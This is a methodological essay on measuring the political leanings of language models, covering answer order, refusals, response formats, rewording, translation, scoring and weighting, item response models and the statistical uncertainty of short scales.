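Some models favour whichever answer comes first. Aldahoul and colleagues put their survey questions to four base models with the answer options in both orders. The base version of Mistral Nemo answered "support" to every question when the options were "support or oppose", and "oppose" to every question when the order was reversed. The researchers left that model out of the analysis. For the other three, agreement between the two orders was above 0.85.

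On the eight-item scale, a model like Mistral Nemo's base version would agree with every statement in one order and disagree with every statement in the other. Agreeing is the left answer to four statements and the right answer to the other four, so the model would score 4 out of 8 both times and look perfectly balanced and stable. Balanced keying keeps this fault from skewing the total but also hides it, so the tester has to compare the answers to each statement across the two orders.

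Chat models also have this problem, to very different degrees. When Aldahoul and colleagues shuffled the answers to their 2022 survey questions, the kappa for agreement across the orders was 0.97 for GPT-4o, 0.53 for the chat version of Mistral Nemo and about zero for Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model they tested. If a model's answer to an item flips with the order, averaging the two orders gives 0.5 for that item, which fairly reflects the lack of a stable answer.

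### Refusals

The tester also needs a rule for replies that take no side. Ceron and colleagues excluded unclear replies and calculated the stance from the rest. When Aldahoul and colleagues checked how much the instructions mattered, they counted refusals and other unusable replies as a third kind of answer, so that if a model stopped answering, that would count as a change in its behaviour. The tester has to choose the rule before seeing the replies, because otherwise it is too easy to settle on the one that gives the more striking result. The next section covers how refusals should enter the score.

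How often a model refuses depends partly on the role the tester gives it. Aldahoul and colleagues normally told each model to pretend to be an American voter. They also tried five other instructions on 92 survey questions, including one that dropped the pretence and one that asked the model to answer "as an LLM". Claude 4.5 Haiku took a side on 98 percent of the questions without the pretence and on 76 percent as an LLM. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 98 and 75 percent.

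GLM 5 Turbo is a more extreme case. When told to pretend to be a voter, it was among the most liberal models on the 2022 questions. But there was no question among the 92 on which it took a side both with the voter instruction and without it. A tester who used only the voter instruction would report a strongly liberal model, even though the plain question gives no stance to report.

The tester should read some of such replies before calling them refusals. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can reach the reply's length limit and return nothing, which is a technical failure and not evidence about its politics. Levy Yeyati and colleagues counted technical failures separately from unusable replies. Of 3,720 planned requests, eight failed because of the provider's rate limit, and only one reply was unusable because of its content.

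### Forced choice, an opt-out or free text

Most early tests of ChatGPT used forced choice, in which the model must pick one of the listed answers. This makes scoring easy and lets the tester compare the answers with those of voters or parties who filled in the same form. But the format can also create a stance, because a chatbot that would normally set out both sides of the death penalty debate has to write "agree" or "disagree". The tester then records a position that ordinary users would not have seen.

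In 2024 Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues made this objection influential with *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. As Faulborn and colleagues recount, they showed that models answer the Political Compass Test differently when allowed to write freely, and that a model's position on the compass changes with how the statements are introduced. These shifts make it hard to say what a model's political position is.

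Faulborn and colleagues tested the objection on a larger scale. They combined three wordings of each statement (the original, a paraphrase and the political opposite) with ten ways of asking, which made 30 versions. One way asked for a number from 1 to 5. The other nine let the model write freely, and ranged from "Please respond to the provided statement" to a request to decide whether the statement was true. If forced choice extracted a model's average answer, the numerical answers would have given about the same result as the free replies.

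They did so for only three of the 11 models. For the other eight, the result was far from the average for the other ways of asking, and the direction of the difference varied. Falcon 7B's chat version moved to the right, while the chat version of Llama 2 13B gave its most left-leaning result. A tester therefore can't correct a forced-choice score by subtracting a known error. Giving the statement without any instruction also produced unusual results for all but one model. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and several are small. Newer ones may be steadier.

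An opt-out such as "neither" or "no opinion" means that a model does not have to invent a position, but models use it at very different rates. Aldahoul and colleagues allowed "neither" when they asked 40 models how they would rule in Supreme Court cases, and eight of the models chose it in more than half the cases. On an eight-item scale, a model that opts out of five items is scored on only three, so its score is not comparable with that of a model that answered all eight.

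The wording of the opt-out also affects how often models use it. On the two tests that offered a neutral answer, Sakhawat and colleagues told models to choose it only when they could not reasonably evaluate the statement. This is close to forced choice, since a model can nearly always evaluate a statement about taxes. An instruction that invites the model to decline whenever reasonable people disagree would produce far more neutral answers, perhaps on every item of a scale of contested issues.

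Free-text answers come closest to what users read. The model answers in its own words, and a person or another program decides whether the reply agrees, disagrees or does neither. This shifts the difficulty from answering to classifying the answer. When two researchers from Faulborn and colleagues' team independently classified 264 replies, their kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.68, so even people who know the project often disagree about how to classify a reply. An off-the-shelf classifier did badly. The team then trained its own on 1,320 replies that one researcher had labelled by hand, and it achieved an F1 score of 0.93 on the labelled test replies, where 1 is perfect.

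But they reached that figure by keeping only the replies about which the classifier was at least 90 percent confident, and so discarded about a third of the data. A classifier will probably be least confident about replies that hedge or give both sides, so discarding them could make a model look more one-sided than it is. A small team with 640 replies can do better by reading the doubtful ones.

Free text is better for claims about what users see, while forced choice is better for comparisons with voters or politicians who also had to choose. If there is money for both, it is worth running the same eight statements in both formats, because a chatbot may agree with a statement when forced to choose but give a balanced essay in free text, and neither format alone would reveal that difference. Even free-text prompts include instructions, and the re-run of the Washington Post's test showed how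 much a word limit can matter.

### Rewording the statements

Ceron and colleagues have run the most thorough tests of this kind. They took 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries and translated them into English. For each statement, they wrote three paraphrases, a negation using "not", and an opposite that reversed the meaning without a negation. They also swapped the order of the answers and repeated the whole procedure under six different instructions. Under each instruction, a statement passed only if the model's stance held across the repeated runs, the paraphrases and both answer orders, and reversed for the negation and the opposite. They used only the passing statements to judge a model's politics.

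Six students responded to 50 of the statements, and to a paraphrase, a negation and an opposite of each, to show how consistently people answer. The table shows some of the results. For negations, the ideal kappa is close to −1, because a consistent respondent who agrees with a statement disagrees with its negation.

| Respondent | Original and paraphrase (kappa) | Original and negation (kappa) | Same answer under all six instructions |
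|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | 83% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | 75% |
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | not tested |

The largest Llama model handled paraphrases as well as the students did, but every model did much worse than the students on negations. For the two smallest models, the answer to "The state should do this" hardly predicted the answer to "The state should not do this". A score built from such answers is weak evidence of a model's political stance, even if it falls clearly on the left.

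On a short scale, it is better to keep the unstable items and report which they are than to drop them. Dropping them is attractive with 239 statements, but with eight it can leave only three or four. Those are probably the items on which the model's stances are firmest, and they may not represent the rest.

All of these models are now old, and the problem has since shrunk, though unevenly. Ceron and colleagues found that reliability rose with model size. Aldahoul and colleagues studied 33 recent and older models that took a side on at least half the questions under every instruction. They compared the answers to their standard instruction with the answers to three rewordings of it, such as "imagine" in place of "pretend", and found an average kappa between 0.7 and 0.8. The average was about 0.7 when the model was not asked to pretend and 0.62 when it was addressed as an LLM. GPT-4o reached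 0.96 on the rewordings, while GPT-5.4, a later model, reached 0.80 on them and only 0.57 when not asked to pretend.

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the verb in the instruction makes essentially no difference to the positions they measure. That is reasonable for a scale of 46 questions but too optimistic for a short one. If a model supports half the items, two sets of answers agree by chance half the time, and a kappa of 0.7 corresponds to an agreement of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. The model then changes its answer to 15 percent of the items, or 1.2 out of eight. Changes in opposite directions cancel, but a one-point shift in the total, from 6 to 5 or 7, would not be surprising.

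Alali and colleagues asked nine models about 24 issues, mostly international ones such as Kashmir, Crimea and the Arab Spring. They treated each model's majority answer to three paraphrases of a direct question as its stance. They then tested whether the stance changed when they reversed the question, added an argument for the other side, added arguments for both sides, or asked in a local language. At least one of these techniques changed the stance in 98 of the 216 combinations of model and issue.

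Reversing the question changed the stance in 27 of the 216 cases, and an opposing argument changed it in 45. The models again differed greatly, with Grok-3-mini changing its stance on five issues and Mistral 7B on 19. Mistral 7B contradicted itself on 11 issues even when the direct question was only paraphrased. Opposing arguments of only a few words were enough to change stances, which is another reason to keep justifications out of the items.

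Some of the reversals may not be real, though. In one pair, the questions were whether the Palestinians are entitled to their land and whether the Israelis are entitled to theirs, and a model can consistently answer yes to both. Other questions, such as whether women should have the same rights as men, get a constant answer from any sensible model, which raises the count of stable cases. The figure of 118 therefore can't be used to predict how stable or unstable a model's answers would be on eight contested American issues.

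### A study that found almost no effect

Sakhawat and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They gave seven models three long political tests, of 62, 46 and 70 statements, and introduced the statements in ten ways, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "What are your thoughts on the following proposition". They calculated how much of the variance in the scores came from the model and how much from the introduction. On the five axes in their main results, the model accounted for 90 to 98 percent and the introduction for less than 2 percent. The model's share was lowest, at 73 percent, on another axis, about authority.

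A share of variance depends on how far apart the models are. If B is the variance between the models' average scores and W is the average variance within a model across the ten introductions, the model's share is roughly

B / (B + W).

On the economic axis of the Political Compass Test, the averages ran from −6.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to +3.0 for Grok 4.1 Fast. The published averages and standard deviations give a B of about 8.4 and a W of about 0.065, so the model's share is 99 percent. (Without Grok, the only model on the right, it is still 96 percent.) If the models lay ten times closer together but reacted to the introductions exactly as before, B would fall to 0.084 and the model's share to 56 percent. A high share therefore shows that the introductions can't obscure the difference between Gemini and Grok, but a tester can't use it to judge how far to trust one chatbot's score.

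The small share of variance attributed to the introductions is also limited because it counts only shifts that the models have in common. If "What are your thoughts" moves one model to the left and another equally far to the right, the two shifts cancel, and the variance goes into the remainder with the run-to-run noise. Faulborn and colleagues found such a pattern. Asking for an opinion made GPT-4 almost perfectly balanced and GPT-3.5 left-leaning. The base version of Llama 2 7B scored moderately left when asked for its opinion and far to the right when asked to "please respond".

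Even so, the effect that Sakhawat and colleagues measured is small in absolute terms. Across the ten introductions, the economic scores had standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.4 points on the 20-point axis. I would expect a small effect, because all ten introductions mean nearly the same thing and sat inside fixed instructions that told the model it was answering a standardized survey and had to return one code. The researchers deliberately kept the statements themselves fixed, because rewording a standard test can undermine any evidence for its validity. That reason doesn't apply to a home-made scale, which has no such evidence.

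Levy Yeyati and colleagues reworded the statements by having a translation program turn the English Political Compass Test into German and back, which changed 53 of the 62 statements. The economic scores of four of their five models rose by 0.9 to 2.5 points, several times the spread that the ten introductions produced. They don't attribute the whole difference to wording, because they collected the two sets of replies in separate sessions. Translating a statement into German and back can also alter its meaning as well as its style. Still, the contrast fits the other evidence that swapping synonyms in the instruction has little effect, while changing the statement or the kind of answer can have a large one.

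Rewording also affects scores on short tests more than on long ones. Suppose a rewording flips one answer in ten, each to the left or to the right at random. On a test of 62 statements, the share of left answers typically changes by 0.04, since most of the flips cancel. On eight statements it changes by 0.11, or nearly one point out of eight. The long tests that Sakhawat and colleagues used therefore favour stable scores.

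So the findings conflict much less than their headlines do. They suggest that a tester who can collect 640 replies should use the four wordings to vary the statements themselves rather than the way the model is asked for its opinion.

### Asking in another language

A model's score can differ between translations of the same test. Levy Yeyati and colleagues used the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass Test, with four runs in each language. GPT-3.5 scored −5.7 on the economic axis in English and −0.9 in French, while Qwen 2.5 stayed within about 0.3 points across all three languages. All five models remained on the economic left in every language, but their order changed. In four or five of the ten possible pairs of models, depending on the language and the axis, the model further to the left in English was further to the right in Spanish or French. Some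 of these pairs were nearly tied in English, so their order could have changed in another English run too.

With new machine translations, 12 of the 13 clearest shifts kept their direction and remained clear, so the official translations don't account for most of this. Rewording the statements within each language affected the results more. GPT-3.5 had scored 2.1 points further right in Spanish than in English, but the shift vanished when the researchers compared the reworded versions. Anyone who finds a difference between two languages should therefore try more than one wording in each before attributing the difference to the language.

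Alali and colleagues found that changing the language of a question changed more stances than reversing the question did. They asked seven of their models about 18 issues in local languages, and the stance changed in 30 of the 126 combinations of model and issue. GPT-4o-mini, for example, sided with Greece over the Aegean islands in Greek and with Turkey in Turkish. The count is somewhat generous, because an issue with two local languages counted as changed if the stance changed in either one. The choice of issues probably affects the count more. Greek and Turkish texts about the Aegean take opposite sides, and a model trained on both may reproduce the side that is more common in the language of the question.

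There is also good evidence that the language of the questions makes little difference. Levy Yeyati and colleagues report that Weeber and colleagues (2026) put 239 statements from voting advice applications to six models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, and found very few significant differences between languages. Weeber and colleagues had first screened 15 models and kept only those that passed robustness tests, so leaving out the erratic models may partly explain why their results differ from those of other studies. Speakers of the five languages also have less to disagree about in ordinary Western European domestic policy than in a territorial dispute.

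The eight statements about American politics might work equally well in Spanish, but a tester has to run the Spanish version to find out. Until then, the score of 6 out of 8 applies only to the model's answers in English, and millions of Americans use chatbots in Spanish.

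## Turning answers into a score

Repeated runs produce hundreds of replies, which the tester then has to combine into a score. The earlier example had only one answer to each of its eight statements, so the calculations from here on use a second invented scale, with eight items and two options each. A tester puts every item to an invented language model, Model A, 200 times, and codes each left answer as −1 and each right answer as +1.

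| Proposal | Left answer | Left answers out of 200 | Item mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | agree | 190 | −0.9 |
| Tighten gun control | agree | 180 | −0.8 |
| Introduce a carbon tax | agree | 200 | −1.0 |
| Keep abortion legal in the first three months | agree | 160 | −0.6 |
| Reduce legal immigration | disagree | 120 | −0.2 |
| Increase police funding | disagree | 50 | +0.5 |
| Raise tariffs on imports | disagree | 140 | −0.4 |
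| Keep the death penalty | disagree | 160 | −0.6 |

On immigration, 80 right answers and 120 left ones give a mean of (80 − 120)/200 = −0.2. The eight means add up to −4.0, so the raw score is −4.0/8 = −0.50. The chatbot in the earlier example scored 0.75, with 1 for a left answer and 0 for a right one. The two scores are equivalent, since both models gave three left answers out of four.

### Averages and majorities

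The tester could also have coded each item by its majority answer. Model A's majority answer is on the left for seven items and on the right for one, so its score would be (−7 + 1)/8 = −0.75. *Political Plasticity* uses both kinds of score for its yes/no questions: the number of questions on which "yes" is more probable than "no", and the average probability of "yes".

Majority coding treats immigration, with 120 left answers, the same as the carbon tax, with 200. It can also magnify small shifts in the answers. If the left answers on immigration fell from 120 to 99, the majority score would move from −0.75 to −0.50, while the average would move by less than 0.03. A test at temperature zero has the same problem, because the model gives its most probable answer nearly every time. Model A would score about −0.75 in such a test and −0.50 in one that samples its answers, with no change in the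 model. The average better describes what a large number of users would get.

### Dropping an item and changing a key

Without police funding, the score is −4.5/7 = −0.64. Dropping an item from a scale of n items changes the score S by (S − x)/(n − 1), where x is the item's mean, so the items whose means are furthest from S have the largest effect. A tester may have a good reason to drop police funding, such as a poll showing that too few Democrats oppose an increase. It would be a mistake to drop it just because the answer looks odd next to the other seven, since it is the only item on which Model A leans right and removing it necessarily makes the model look more left-wing.

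The table counts opposition to higher tariffs as left. With the opposite key, which fitted the parties of 2006, the tariff item's mean becomes +0.4 and the score becomes −0.40. Reversing an item's key changes the score by 2|x|/n, so an error changes the score most on items where the model is most one-sided. A wrong key would shift the score by 0.25 on the carbon tax item but only 0.05 on the immigration item.

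The two keys use different meanings of "left". If the left answer is the one more Democrats than Republicans currently give, the key has to change when the parties do. If it is the answer that gives the state a larger role in the economy, support for tariffs has always been on the left, even though the parties have changed their positions. Either definition can work, but a score is hard to interpret if it uses the first for tariffs and the second for the minimum wage. I think the party definition better suits a short scale about current politics, because a poll can settle most disputes about which answer is on the left.

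An old scoring key can also become outdated without any item switching between left and right. *Navigating the digital spectrum* points out that the Political Compass Test has been online since 2001, apparently without substantial revision, and that some issues that once divided left from right may since have reached broad consensus.

### What to do with refusals

Suppose Model A always refuses to answer the abortion item and everything else stays the same. Dropping the item gives a score of −3.4/7, or about −0.49. Counting the refusals as zero gives −3.4/8, or about −0.43.

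Dropping the item has the same effect as filling the gap with the mean of the other seven. This assumes that Model A would have answered on abortion much as it did on the other items, which is doubtful if its developer trained it to avoid abortion in particular.

Counting refusals as zero treats a refusal as a position halfway between left and right. This makes some sense for measuring how far the answers lean overall, since a refusal favors neither side. But a model that refuses every question then gets the same score as one whose strong left and right answers cancel out.

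Research on people gives another reason for caution about the midpoint. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which respondents used a middle category to express moderate agreement or indecision, or to avoid disclosing their views. One of these studies found that a middle category makes items on polarising topics less valid. Wachter and colleagues therefore left out the middle category and gave refusals a separate one.

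The tester can also calculate how much the missing answers could change the score. Model A would have scored −0.55 if it had given only left answers on abortion, and −0.30 if it had given only right answers. Each fully refused item adds 0.25 to the width of this range. With four refusals out of eight, the range would be one point wide, and no rule for handling refusals could make the score usable.

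Refusal rates differ between models and between languages, so comparing their scores needs particular care. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models in 14 languages with the Political Compass Test. Almost none of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were unusable in English, but more than a quarter were in Russian. A difference between its English and Russian scores could come partly from the items that dropped out.

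The remedy is to compare only items with valid answers on both sides. Levy Yeyati and colleagues did this for every pair of languages and did not fill in missing values. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of how models adapt to a user's stated politics, also found large differences in how often models answered. Its main effect held up when the analysis was limited to questions answered under every stated ideology.

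### Weights, open and hidden

Any of these averages is a special case of

S = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₈),

where x₁ is the mean of the first item and w₁ its weight. The plain mean sets every weight to 1. That looks like no choice at all, but it again favours social issues, since only three of the items are economic (the minimum wage, the carbon tax and tariffs). The economic items average −0.77 and the social ones −0.34. Giving the two groups equal weight moves the score to −0.55. Counting immigration three times, on the ground that voters care about it more, moves it to −0.44.

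No weighting can be neutral, because each one implies a view of how much each issue matters. Equal weights are at least easy to understand. If the tester also publishes the mean for each of the eight items, readers who disagree with the weights can quickly apply their own.

The Political Compass Test's website returns two coordinates but doesn't disclose how it weights the answers. To reconstruct the weights for *Navigating the digital spectrum*, published in September 2026, researchers submitted 372 sets of random answers to the site and recorded the coordinates. They then fitted a linear model to 322 of the results and used it to predict the other 50. Its typical error was about 0.003 points on the 20-point axes, so the reconstruction is close to exact.

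Of the 62 statements, 18 count towards the economic axis and 43 towards the social axis. The remaining statement, that a genuine free market requires restrictions on the ability of "predator multinationals" to create monopolies, counts towards neither. The researchers confirmed on the site that changing the answer to it leaves the coordinates unchanged. An earlier reconstruction, which Gurgurov and colleagues used, had 17 economic and 45 social statements.

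Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average, but the social coordinate by only 0.47. This is mostly because both axes span 20 points, but the economic axis has 18 items and the social axis has 43. The weights also vary within each axis, from 0.75 to 1.38 points for economic items and from 0.36 to 0.57 for social ones. One economic item can therefore count nearly twice as much as another, and the test's makers haven't published the reasons.

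The weights affect how far meaningless answers can move a model's score. If a model answers at random, its economic score has 1.6 times the standard deviation of its social score, because the economic score depends on fewer, more heavily weighted items. A tendency to give the same answer distorts the social score more. Agreeing moves the economic score one way on nine items and the other way on another nine, but the social items split 12 to 31. A model that answers "strongly disagree" to everything scores in the middle of the economic axis and more than four points off centre on the social one.

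In the last step of the scoring, Levy Yeyati and colleagues add up the weighted answers on each axis, then divide the economic sum by 8 and add 0.38, and divide the social sum by 19.5 and add 2.41. These constants only put the sums on the familiar scale. They aren't based on any population, so zero is not necessarily the position of an average voter.

### Separate scores for left and right statements

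Faulborn and colleagues score agreement with left-wing and right-wing statements separately before combining the two. For the replies to the statements of one side, let A be the number that agree, D the number that disagree and N the number that are neutral. The net agreement with that side is

B = (A − D) / (A + D + N),

and the final score is

(B for right-wing statements − B for left-wing statements) / 2.

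The score runs from −1 to 1, and negative scores are left-wing. Model A's first four items are left-wing proposals, and it agrees with them in 730 of 800 answers and disagrees in 70, a net agreement of 0.825. The last four are right-wing proposals, and it agrees with them in 330 answers and disagrees in 470, a net agreement of −0.175. The score is (−0.175 − 0.825)/2 = −0.50, which equals the plain mean because each side has four items.

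Adding the two parts together loses information. Model A strongly supports the left-wing proposals but only weakly opposes the right-wing ones. It may tend to agree with whatever is proposed, or it may be less left-wing on immigration and policing than on wages and guns. Model A's scale can't distinguish between these explanations because its two halves cover different issues. Faulborn and colleagues avoided this problem by also testing a reversed version of every statement.

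Their formula counts neutral replies in the denominator, which pulls the score towards zero, but excludes replies that have nothing to do with the statement. If 50 replies agree, 10 disagree and 40 are neutral, net agreement is (50 − 10) / 100 = 0.40. Excluding the neutral replies as well would raise it to 0.67.

### Estimating the weights from the answers

All of these scores use weights fixed in advance, whereas an item response model estimates the weights from the answers. Psychologists developed these models for tests such as exams, where some questions are harder than others and some are better at separating strong candidates from weak ones. Political scientists use them to place legislators on a political scale based on their votes.

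The model gives each respondent a position θ on a line, here from left to right, and each item a curve. In the two-parameter logistic model, the probability that a respondent at θ gives the right-wing answer is

P = exp(α(θ − β)) / (1 + exp(α(θ − β))).

The difficulty, β, is the position at which this probability is one half. On an item with a high β, such as banning abortion without exceptions, only respondents far to the right are likely to give the right-wing answer. If β is low, even respondents somewhat left of centre are likely to give it. Police funding might be a low-β item, which would explain Model A's answers even if the model is not right-wing on crime.

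The discrimination, α, is the steepness of the curve. For an item with β = 0 and α = 1, the probability of a right-wing answer rises from 27 percent at θ = −1 to 73 percent at θ = 1. If α is 3, it rises from 5 to 95 percent. If α is zero, as it might be for a question about changing the clocks, the answer gives no information about the respondent's position. A negative α means that respondents further right are less likely to give the supposedly right-wing answer, which is often due to a mistake in the key.

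Once α and β are known for every item, the estimate of θ depends only on a weighted sum of the answers, in which a right-wing answer counts α and a left-wing answer counts zero. An item with α = 3 therefore has three times the weight of one with α = 1. If all items have the same α, the estimates rank respondents who answered every item in the same order as the plain mean does.

Many tests offer four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Coding them 0, 1, 2 and 3 assumes the steps between them are equally large. The generalized partial credit model drops this assumption by giving each of the three steps its own threshold. If a respondent picks one of two neighbouring answers, the probability that it is the higher one follows a logistic curve of the same shape for all three steps.

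The weight a score gives to strong answers can greatly affect the result. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, telling Gemma 3 27B to answer as a centrist cut its share of "strongly" answers on the economic items from 61 to 21 percent, but the share of items it answered on the left fell only from 71 to 64 percent. A score that counts intensity would therefore show a much larger move to the centre than a simple count of agree and disagree.

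### Refusal first, direction second

Wachter and colleagues applied item response models to both refusals and political direction. They wrote 105 statements about American politics and put them to six models: GPT-3.5, Llama 3.2 1B, and versions of each that they had trained to take one side. The models answered in free text, and another language model sorted each reply into one of four degrees of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

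The first stage uses the two-parameter logistic model for the probability of a refusal. θ is the language model's tendency to refuse, and β is the value of θ at which it refuses a particular item half the time. The second stage applies the generalized partial credit model to only the replies that took a side, with a new θ for the language model's position between left and right. If a language model refuses an item 40 percent of the time and gives the right-wing answer in a quarter of its other replies, it gives that answer 0.6 × 0.25 = 15 percent of the time overall.

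Counting refusals separately made a large difference. GPT-3.5 refused 92.6 percent of the time and the untrained Llama 55 percent, while the versions trained to favor one side refused between 0.4 and 12.6 percent. A forced-choice test would have hidden these differences. Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary models are less ideological than earlier studies suggested. The refusal rates support this as a claim about how often models take sides, but the evidence about which side they favor is weaker, because GPT-3.5 took a side on only about eight of the 105 statements per run, and those eight may not be typical of the rest.

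Anyone reusing the method will need to correct the published formula. Wachter and colleagues print a minus sign in the denominator, in both the preprint and the published version, where the formula above has a plus. With the minus sign, the formula divides by zero when θ = β and gives a "probability" of −1.58 when α(θ − β) = 1. They also describe the second stage as conditional on an answer at or above the lower of the two categories, when it should be conditional on an answer in one of those two categories. They fitted the models with a standard software package, so the errors are probably confined to the text.

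A more serious problem is that the data come from too few models. Wachter and colleagues followed a rule of thumb that calls for at least five respondents per item, and collected 105 runs from each of six models, or 630 "respondents". But runs of the same model mostly repeat one another, so there are effectively only six respondents, four of them trained to be partisan. The estimated discriminations (α) reflect this. The plotted scale for the refusal stage goes up to about 30, and an item with α = 30 goes from a 1 percent to a 99 percent chance of refusal within a third of a standard deviation. One would expect curves that steep when some models refuse almost everything, others refuse almost nothing, and hardly any fall in between.

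Some of the scoring keys are odd too. Wachter and colleagues score agreement as left-leaning for the statements that migrants who are allowed to stay "should be grateful for that" and that people on higher incomes should have more comfortable access to state-funded healthcare. If the respondents were varied, negative discriminations would help to expose such mistakes.

### Why a plain mean is often better

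One respondent isn't enough to estimate the two-parameter model. Model A's answers give eight numbers, the share of right-wing answers to each item, but the two-parameter model has 17 unknowns: an α and a β for every item, plus Model A's θ. On police funding, where 75 percent of the answers are right-wing, α = 1 fits perfectly with θ = 0 and β = −1.1, but it fits just as well with θ = 2 and β = 0.9. β can be adjusted in the same way for every item with mixed answers, so we can't tell from the data whether Model A is centrist or right-wing. Another 10,000 runs would measure the eight shares more precisely but wouldn't solve this problem.

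Estimating the shape of the curves requires respondents at different positions. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) obtained them for a personality questionnaire by having many models answer in different personas and under two sets of instructions. It counted each completed questionnaire as a respondent and fitted one statistical model to all of them. It excluded incomplete questionnaires, but doing so with political items would discard many respondents, because models often refuse to answer such items. Using personas also assumes that a model playing a conservative distinguishes between the items in the same way as a model that leans conservative without being asked.

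The zero point is arbitrary even when the fit is good. These researchers follow the usual convention of giving θ a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across respondents, so a score of zero is the average of whoever is in the data. Adding ten left-wing personas would shift every other respondent's score to the right.

For eight items and a handful of models, the plain mean is the better choice. Readers can check it by hand, it doesn't change when somebody adds another model, and it doesn't need weights that can't be estimated from so little data. The tester can still borrow the best idea from Wachter and colleagues and report refusals separately: "Model A refused one item in eight and scored −0.49 on the rest." An interval around the −0.49 would show how far off it might be.

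Item response models become worthwhile with hundreds of genuinely different respondents, especially if they didn't all answer the same items. Even then, it is sensible to calculate both scores. *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (2025) compares a gun-issue score for American state legislators with item response estimates from the same votes, then repeats its analysis with those estimates to check whether the conclusions depend on the scoring method. If a conclusion holds under only one method, the tester should say so.

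## How many questions are enough, and how uncertain the score is

Model A scored −0.50 on eight items with 200 runs each. A tester can calculate two 95 percent intervals for that score, −0.54 to −0.46 or −0.90 to −0.10. The narrow interval shows how much the score might change if Model A answered the same eight items again, and the wide one shows how much it might change with eight other suitable items.

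### Noise from the runs and from the items

The narrow interval covers only run-to-run noise. If an item's mean is m, a single answer, coded −1 or +1, has a variance of 1 − m². The variance is zero for the carbon tax, where all 200 answers were on the left, and 0.96 for immigration, where they were almost evenly split. It averages 0.55 over the eight items. Dividing this average by the 1,600 replies gives the variance of the score, whose square root is the standard error, about 0.018. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score.

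The wide interval treats the eight items as a sample from a larger set of suitable issues. Their means run from −1.0 to +0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.48, so the standard error is 0.48/√8 = 0.17. Because eight items give only a rough estimate of that standard deviation, the interval uses a multiplier of 2.36 instead of 1.96. The interval is therefore −0.50 ± 0.40.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the second approach for tests of language models in general. Miller imagines that the questions come from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions, and splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers. With K items and R runs of each, the variance is

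(I + E/R) / K,

where I is the variance between the items' true means (0.23 for Model A) and E is the average variance of a single answer (0.55). With one run per item, Model A's standard error would be 0.31. Ten runs reduce it to 0.19 and 200 runs to 0.17, where it would stay even with a million runs, because R divides only the second term.

Adding items reduces both terms. With 32 items of the same spread, the standard error is 0.085 and the interval is about ±0.17. The number of items a tester needs depends on how far the score is from the value they want to rule out. Eight items are enough to distinguish a score of −0.50 from an even split between left and right answers, but a score of −0.20 would need about 25 and a score of −0.10 more than 90.

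Setting the temperature to zero makes the uncertainty from the choice of items harder to see. Repeated runs would show no noise, but Model A's item means would all be −1 or +1, which would raise the standard error from the choice of items to 0.25. For this reason, Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with no run-to-run noise. On a test of 100 true-or-false questions, one model always gets the same 50 right and another always gets the same 52 right, so the second model wins every time the test is repeated. But the number a model gets right would typically vary by about five from one set of 100 questions to another, so a lead of two is weak evidence that the second model is better.

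A common mistake is to treat all the replies as independent. Model A's 1,600 replies would then give an interval of about ±0.04, but as evidence about issues in general they are equivalent to only about 26 replies to 26 different items. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, reports this error in its own statistics. Its 8,830 responses came from the same 350 prompts, repeated across models and conditions. Responses to the same prompt resembled one another, so the effective sample was about 1,716, and the published intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. The main effects kept their direction in an analysis that allowed for the repetition.

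The newspaper's chatbot gave one answer to each of eight statements, and its score has the widest interval of all. Wilson's method, a standard one for small samples, gives an interval of 0.41 to 0.93 for 6 out of 8. That range includes 0.5, so the eight answers alone can't rule out that the chatbot divides its answers evenly on issues of this kind.

### What the sampling assumption requires

The formula for the wide interval assumes that items are drawn at random from a describable set, but a tester chose Model A's items. If the tester picked issues from the news, the interval at best covers other items the same tester might have picked from the same news. It doesn't cover the difference between those issues and politics as a whole. If the items favour one side, as the fringe questions in the Washington Post's test did, adding more of the same kind only narrows the interval around the wrong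 number.

*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, calculates its intervals by resampling its 225 short scenarios 2,000 times. It says the intervals hold on the assumption that the scenarios are a representative sample of a broader domain. It also says which kinds of variation the intervals leave out, and most reports of a political score would be better if they included a similar statement.

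A tester can also make the assumption true by writing 60 items that pass the screens for contested issues, sorting them into economic and social, and having a computer draw four from each group at random. The interval would then apply to the full list of 60, which readers can inspect. But language models don't get tired, and running 60 questions costs little more than running eight, so a tester who has the list might as well ask all of it. The main reason to draw a smaller set is to reduce the human work of checking the wording and reading the replies.

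The items also have to be independent. Suppose the tester reaches 32 items by writing four questions on each of the original eight issues. If Model A answers all four questions on an issue alike, the standard error stays at 0.17, although the formula for 32 independent items would give 0.085. Miller shows how to correct for such clusters of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error for an Anthropic model was three times the uncorrected one.

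### Half a million questionnaires from the same 50 statements

Voting advice applications provide the best evidence of how much the choice of items matters. *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection* (Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans, 2009) starts from the 50 statements that political scientists had shortlisted for the Belgian Doe de Stemtest in 2007. The list was balanced across issues, and the parties had already answered it. A polling firm asked a random sample of 1,000 Dutch-speaking Belgians about all 50 statements by telephone.

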